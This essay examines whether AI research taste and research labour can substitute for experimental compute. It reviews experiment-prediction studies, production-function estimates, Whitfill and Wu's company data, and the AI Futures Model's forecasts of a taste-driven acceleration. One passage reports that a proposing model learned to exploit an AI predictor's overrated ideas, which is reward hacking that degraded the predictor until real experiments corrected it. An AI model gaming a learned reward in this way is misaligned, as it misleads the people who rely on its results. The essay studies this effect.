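In *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online discussion, a commenter says that the best researchers have nearly the same brains as good ones, yet may learn about ten times as much from each experiment. The commenter infers that much better research taste must be possible, and that with enough of it "you don't need to do experiments at all", because one could work out the next design from existing results.

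In a more modest reply, Greenblatt suggests training AI systems to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, both small and large. A person could hardly practise on so many, but an AI system could, and each result would clearly show how good its prediction was. Researchers would then skip experiments with near-certain results and use their computing power on more informative ones. An experiment with a 95% chance of success provides only 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for an experiment with an even chance. Greenblatt says he has no strong view on how much this would speed up research.

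Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a small language model on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written and run on 17 Kaggle tasks. Given a new program, the model predicts the error messages, the training log and the final score without running it. Its predicted score was within 5% of the true score for 78.1% of programs, compared with 55.2% for a simple rule that copies a typical result from the same task and 18.6% for a much larger model without this training.

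The new programs came from the same 17 tasks as the earlier programs the model had been shown, which averaged about 29,000 per task. Its predictions could be much less accurate on an unfamiliar task. Even on familiar tasks, Ko and colleagues' system runs a program for real whenever the model's confidence is low or it predicts a new best score. An AI agent that used these predictions reached average results up to 22.1% better than one that didn't, and spent less time on real runs.

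### Deduction or compressed experience

A model could predict an experiment's result by reasoning from how training works or by remembering what happened in similar experiments. More reasoning should improve its predictions if it relies mainly on reasoning, whereas more records of past experiments should improve them if it relies mainly on memory.

For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 real experiments on training and running language models, which had used 171,862 GPU hours. They then asked models to rank untested changes by how much each would help. The table shows Opus 5's scores for ranking changes to a small language model, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the true ranking.

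| What Opus 5 had | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| No records, low reasoning effort | 0.61 |
| No records, maximum reasoning effort | 0.65 |
| Records of earlier experiments, low reasoning effort | 0.89 |

Records helped about seven times as much as thinking. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13 models, and the worst model with records (0.64) beat the best model without them (0.62). Wen and colleagues similarly found that training GPT-4.1 on only the outcomes of past comparisons raised its accuracy to 77%, while training it to write out its reasoning first left it at 48%. They suspect that the reasoning it was trained on was poor, because GPT-4.1 had produced it before it was good at the task.

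Thinking helps in some tests. In the Kaggle experiments, Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 35% of the variation in results at the lowest reasoning effort and 49% at the highest. The model had no records of earlier experiments, but its training data probably contained a great deal about machine learning, perhaps including discussions of those same competitions.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples looks more like deduction. The proposed change involved a variant of the Muon optimiser, in a set-up that already used Muon. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so a statistical method that copies the nearest past results predicted an improvement of 0.018. Opus 5, without any records, predicted that the change would make the result 0.035 worse, and the measured result was 0.036 worse. It seems to have inferred how the change would affect that particular set-up, which a simple lookup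 couldn't do.

I think skill at predicting results is mostly compressed experience, with some reasoning about how to apply it. It can save a great deal of computing, but somebody has to run the original experiments. Wang and colleagues gave Opus 5 the records of 244 experiments and let it choose 24 new ones over eight rounds. Its best result improved on the original set-up by 15.8% more than it did without the records. That is a modest gain from ten times as many experiments as it chose, though a laboratory could reuse the records for many later searches.

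### Ideas unlike the earlier ones

Records of past experiments also help, to some extent, to predict results in new set-ups. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 5 records from four set-ups for training language models and asked about a fifth, its average ranking score rose from 0.63 to 0.73. However, the changes were of familiar kinds, and the records came from models of similar size.

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one AI model to propose improvements to language models, using another model's predictions as the reward. The proposed ideas therefore changed during training. Running every proposal would have been far too expensive, since they estimated that 25,600 proposals at 45 GPU hours each would cost over $16 million.

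The predicting model started with the records of 100 real experiments. Early in training, it picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end, its accuracy had fallen to 37%, worse than guessing. The proposing model had learned to produce ideas that the predictor rated highly, and these increasingly included ideas it overrated. For example, the predictor predicted that one change of optimiser would help when it did harm. That change grew from 30% to 79% of the proposals for one family of models.

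Lin and colleagues largely fixed this by occasionally running some of the proposals that the predictor scored highest and adding the results to its records. Its accuracy then stayed above 60%, and the harmful optimiser change fell to 8% of proposals. In the main version, they ran 200 experiments in total, while the predictor scored roughly 25,000 proposals. This avoided most of the experiments, but it depended on continuing to run some, particularly on the ideas that looked best.

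The proposing model also did well on a family of language models that Lin and colleagues had left out of its training, so what it learned wasn't limited to the models in its training. But in the main test on ordinary language models, 39% of its proposals made the models worse.

None of these experiments involved an idea as new as batch normalisation was in 2015. One could train a predictor only on text and results from before that year and test it on later methods. If it distinguished batch normalisation and residual networks from the many ideas that failed, that would be much better evidence that predictive skill extends to unfamiliar ideas.

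## Estimates of how far research labour can replace compute

TasteVal compares individual researchers, but the argument about insight is usually about whole companies. If a laboratory had a vast number of artificial researchers and no new chips, how much faster would it progress? Economists have a standard formula for questions like this:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and Y is the pace at which AI software improves. All three start at 1, today's level. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute, and ρ sets how easily labour can replace compute. At ρ = 1 the contributions of compute and labour add up, and as ρ falls, each becomes less useful without the other.

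Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, only the first term remains, and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5, this ceiling is 2^5 = 32 for ρ = −0.2 and 2^2.5, or about 5.7, for ρ = −0.4. The table gives the pace of progress for α = 0.5 and fixed compute.

| ρ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
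| 0 | 1.41 | 10 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

### The argument from factories

Epoch AI used this model to argue that progress from software alone would soon stall. It cited a 2014 estimate by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval for American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch thought this value would stop a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold, though it acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research. Davidson, who quotes the argument in his note for Forethought, says that economists' estimates for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

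He doubts that such figures apply to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many powers of ten. The first three rows of the table differ by about 2% when labour doubles but by a factor of nearly 180 when it grows a millionfold, so data on twofold changes can hardly determine the effect of a millionfold increase.

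Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent production methods suited to a new mix of labour and capital. Davidson thinks fast artificial researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. They could also pick whichever route to better AI needs the least compute, for example by running smaller experiments, which have no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

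He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. This step is weaker than the others because the ceiling is the point in dispute, and he chooses ρ to fit his own view of it. Overall, he gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone will have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

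### More researchers or better ones

Davidson also points out that the economic data cover firms that hired more workers, not firms whose workers became smarter. Research depends much more on intelligence than manufacturing does, so the gains from smarter researchers could be larger than the formula implies.

For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute a factor of 3.25 to choosing better experiments.

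One estimate is that raising everyone at a real company to the top level would speed up its research by only about 2.5 times, because the company already employs some of the best people. The guesses of eight friends are weak evidence even for that figure, and they cover only the range of human ability, so they can't show whether the gains continue beyond it.

Whether smarter researchers raise the ceiling depends on whether their intelligence acts like an increase in L or in K. If one researcher does the work of ten ordinary ones, L goes up but the ceiling doesn't change. If she learns as much from one experiment as her colleagues learn from two, the laboratory has in effect doubled K, and the ceiling doubles too. TasteVal's compute multiplier measures this second kind of gain. If Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 held for an entire company, a ceiling of 5.7 would rise to 13. That's a large assumption,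 since each TasteVal experiment ran on one chip.

### The weight on compute

Davidson sets α at 0.5 throughout and treats it as less important than ρ. But the ceiling is very sensitive to it, as these figures for ρ = −0.2 show:

| α | Pace after losing 90% of compute | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 41% | 243 |
| 1/2 | 28% | 32 |
| 2/3 | 19% | 7.6 |

Researchers' guesses support the top row. In an informal poll that Kokotajlo and Lifland report, the median guess among six AI safety researchers was that they would keep 60% of their pace with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more compute.

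Spending data suggest that the bottom row is the most accurate. At today's levels, 1% more compute raises the pace of progress by α%, so a company that divides its budget efficiently should spend a fraction α of it on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training a model, which would make α about two-thirds.

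Neither method is very reliable. The salary estimate covers the development of particular models rather than research as a whole. The poll is open to Erdil's objection that a researcher who loses compute can still use the discoveries of colleagues who haven't. Still, the two methods give ceilings that differ by a factor of 32 for the same value of ρ, so even a perfect measurement of ρ wouldn't determine the ceiling.

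### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replaced the factory data with figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations cover 2014 to 2024, though only DeepMind has figures for every year.

Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and Whitfill and Wu used the companies' responses to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 2, a 1% fall in the relative price of compute leads a company to use about 2% more compute per employee. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

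Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute for compute, with no ceiling. They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

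The same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, while the largest training runs come to need 100 times as much compute. In response, a company buys 100 times as much research compute per employee.

| What the company is buying | Price relative to wages | Amount per employee | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10 times lower | 100 times higher | 2 |
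| Experiments at the largest scale | 10 times higher | Unchanged | 0 |

In the first row, the company bought far more compute as it got cheaper, as one would expect if compute can easily replace labour. In the second, it kept buying as much of an input that got more expensive, which suggests it had no alternative.

The second estimate has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of full-scale experiments therefore never changes in their data. They acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed much over time.

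The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when compute prices were calculated in a different way. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is slightly below 1, the threshold between substitutes and complements, which is the most important distinction in its theory. With α = 0.5, an estimate of 0.89 would put the ceiling at about 325, so compute might not limit progress for a long time. Both estimates also treat all employees as equally skilled, so they can't be used to test Davidson's reply about smarter researchers.

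Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive in a September 2026 paper. Whitfill and Wu evidently agree, since they are two of its nine authors. Besides the poor data, they write, nobody knows whether research on larger models needs larger experiments.

### Whether small runs can stand in for large ones

If a researcher can learn what she needs from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest run, she can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their second model and point out that it doesn't affect their estimate of σ as long as it stays constant. But a more insightful researcher might well increase it by working out which small experiments reveal how a large model will behave. The rules that let step sizes carry over to wider networks are an example of such insight.

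Davidson argues that large experiments can't be essential to algorithmic progress. Over the past decade, the biggest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world had enough chips for fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If such experiments were the bottleneck, he says, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence that most discoveries don't need a full-size experiment. It doesn't show what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, because the total compute for experiments was growing rapidly throughout.

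A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, is the main evidence on the other side. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it found that improvements in the main stage of language-model training multiplied efficiency by about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the largest scale. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8 times and 98 times, so someone who tested the improvements only on small models would have missed most of their value.

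Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula, in which a model's capability is T multiplied by whichever is smaller, A or T. T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Suppose a researcher improves A from 10 to 100:

| Training compute (T) | Capability with A = 10 | Capability with A = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The large experiment shows a tenfold gain and the small one shows none. Raising A further to 1,000 would add nothing at either size, so the company would need more compute before better algorithms helped again.

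Nobody claims that real networks follow this formula exactly. Hugging Face found small runs useful for choosing SmolLM3's design, but its test model was a third the size of the final one, a much smaller gap than a factor of a thousand.

The pattern may also reflect companies' priorities. They expected to build ever larger models, so they had little reason to develop methods that work best on small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company with a fixed supply of chips might look for different algorithms and make good progress with them, as some university laboratories do today. That's plausible, but Gundlach's findings can't confirm it because they come from a period when compute kept growing.

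### A model in which taste multiplies everything

Kokotajlo, Lifland and two colleagues published the AI Futures Model in December 2025 to forecast how quickly AI research would accelerate. It treats research effort as a product:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on coding labour and experimental compute, through a formula like the one above with a ρ of about −0.16. With fixed compute, throughput would therefore reach a ceiling even with unlimited programmers. Taste isn't subject to that ceiling, because it multiplies the value of whatever experiments the company can run. The model limits taste too, but only at a level far beyond that of humans.

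This makes it possible for taste alone to produce faster and faster progress. Let S be the efficiency of the software. Improvements get harder to find as S rises, which slows its growth rate in proportion to S^−β. But better software also makes the AI researchers more capable, and their taste grows as S^m. If throughput and training compute stay fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to

S^(m − β)

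If m is greater than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. This case is called a taste-only singularity in the model. Each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last if m − β = 0.2, and about 15% more if m − β = −0.2.

The figure for how fast taste improves was a matter of judgement until recently, when Jaffe and Sherburn replaced it with a measurement from TasteVal. They compared each model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single scale. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points on the index, whereas Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 implied a doubling about every 8 points.

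| Result of 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that taste improves as fast in research on the largest models as on their one-chip tasks. It also assumes that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve at the same rate.

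Even without those assumptions, the measurement is too imprecise to rule out Kokotajlo's figure of 8 points per doubling, because its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8. The result also depends heavily on treating the recent models as the start of a lasting trend, since the multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points before GPT-5.2. None of the TasteVal submissions contained a new invention, so the trend reflects growing skill at combining known methods, and that growth could stop.

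### How close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues use a different approach that doesn't require knowing the whole production function. They ask how much an increase in AI capability raises research productivity, and how much it would have to raise it for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate that productivity would have to rise by about 15% for each point on the Epoch index.

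They roughly estimate the actual gain per point from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI tools had no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below 15%. They think the engineers' figure is probably too high, and they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

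Jaffe and Sherburn added research taste, which the original calculation leaves out. A doubling of taste every 4.6 points makes each unit of experimental compute about 15% more productive per point. This is almost exactly the threshold, but it applies only to the part of the budget spent on AI-directed experiments. The rest of the gain has to come from AI doing more research with each unit of compute it uses for thinking, an increase that Cunningham and colleagues put at 15–30% per point.

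Suppose that figure is 25%. A fully automated laboratory that splits its budget equally between experiments and AI thinking gains about 20% per point, enough to keep accelerating. If a third of the budget still pays human researchers and the rest is split equally, the gain falls to about 13%, which is too little to sustain the acceleration. So the calculation has little bearing on today's companies, which still employ many researchers.

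### Randomised trials

A direct way to measure how far labour can replace compute is to vary both deliberately. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could randomly give teams different amounts of research labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. As cheaper alternatives, they propose using AI systems in place of the human researchers, or asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

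The managers' answers would help to determine α. At ρ = −0.2, doubling compute speeds up progress by about 25% if α is 1/3 and by 57% if it is 2/3. But the answers would provide almost no information about ρ, because doubling the staff speeds up progress by 40% at ρ = −0.2 and 38% at ρ = −0.4, and no manager can guess that precisely. A hundredfold increase in labour would separate those two values, giving 6.0 and 3.9 times the original pace. No company can give a team a hundred times as many people, but it could provide a hundred times as much AI labour. A trial with AI labour would be cheaper than one with extra staff, and may also be more informative.

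METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, let AI agents spend increasing amounts on speeding up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, and their returns fell more slowly. The agents' spending covered both thinking and chips, however, so the result doesn't show which one limited their progress.

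A proper trial would have to control research labour and compute separately. It would also have to stop teams from borrowing one another's discoveries, because borrowing would make a team with little compute look more productive than it was. To check whether small experiments had led the teams to the right conclusions, the company would need to test their best ideas in much larger training runs.
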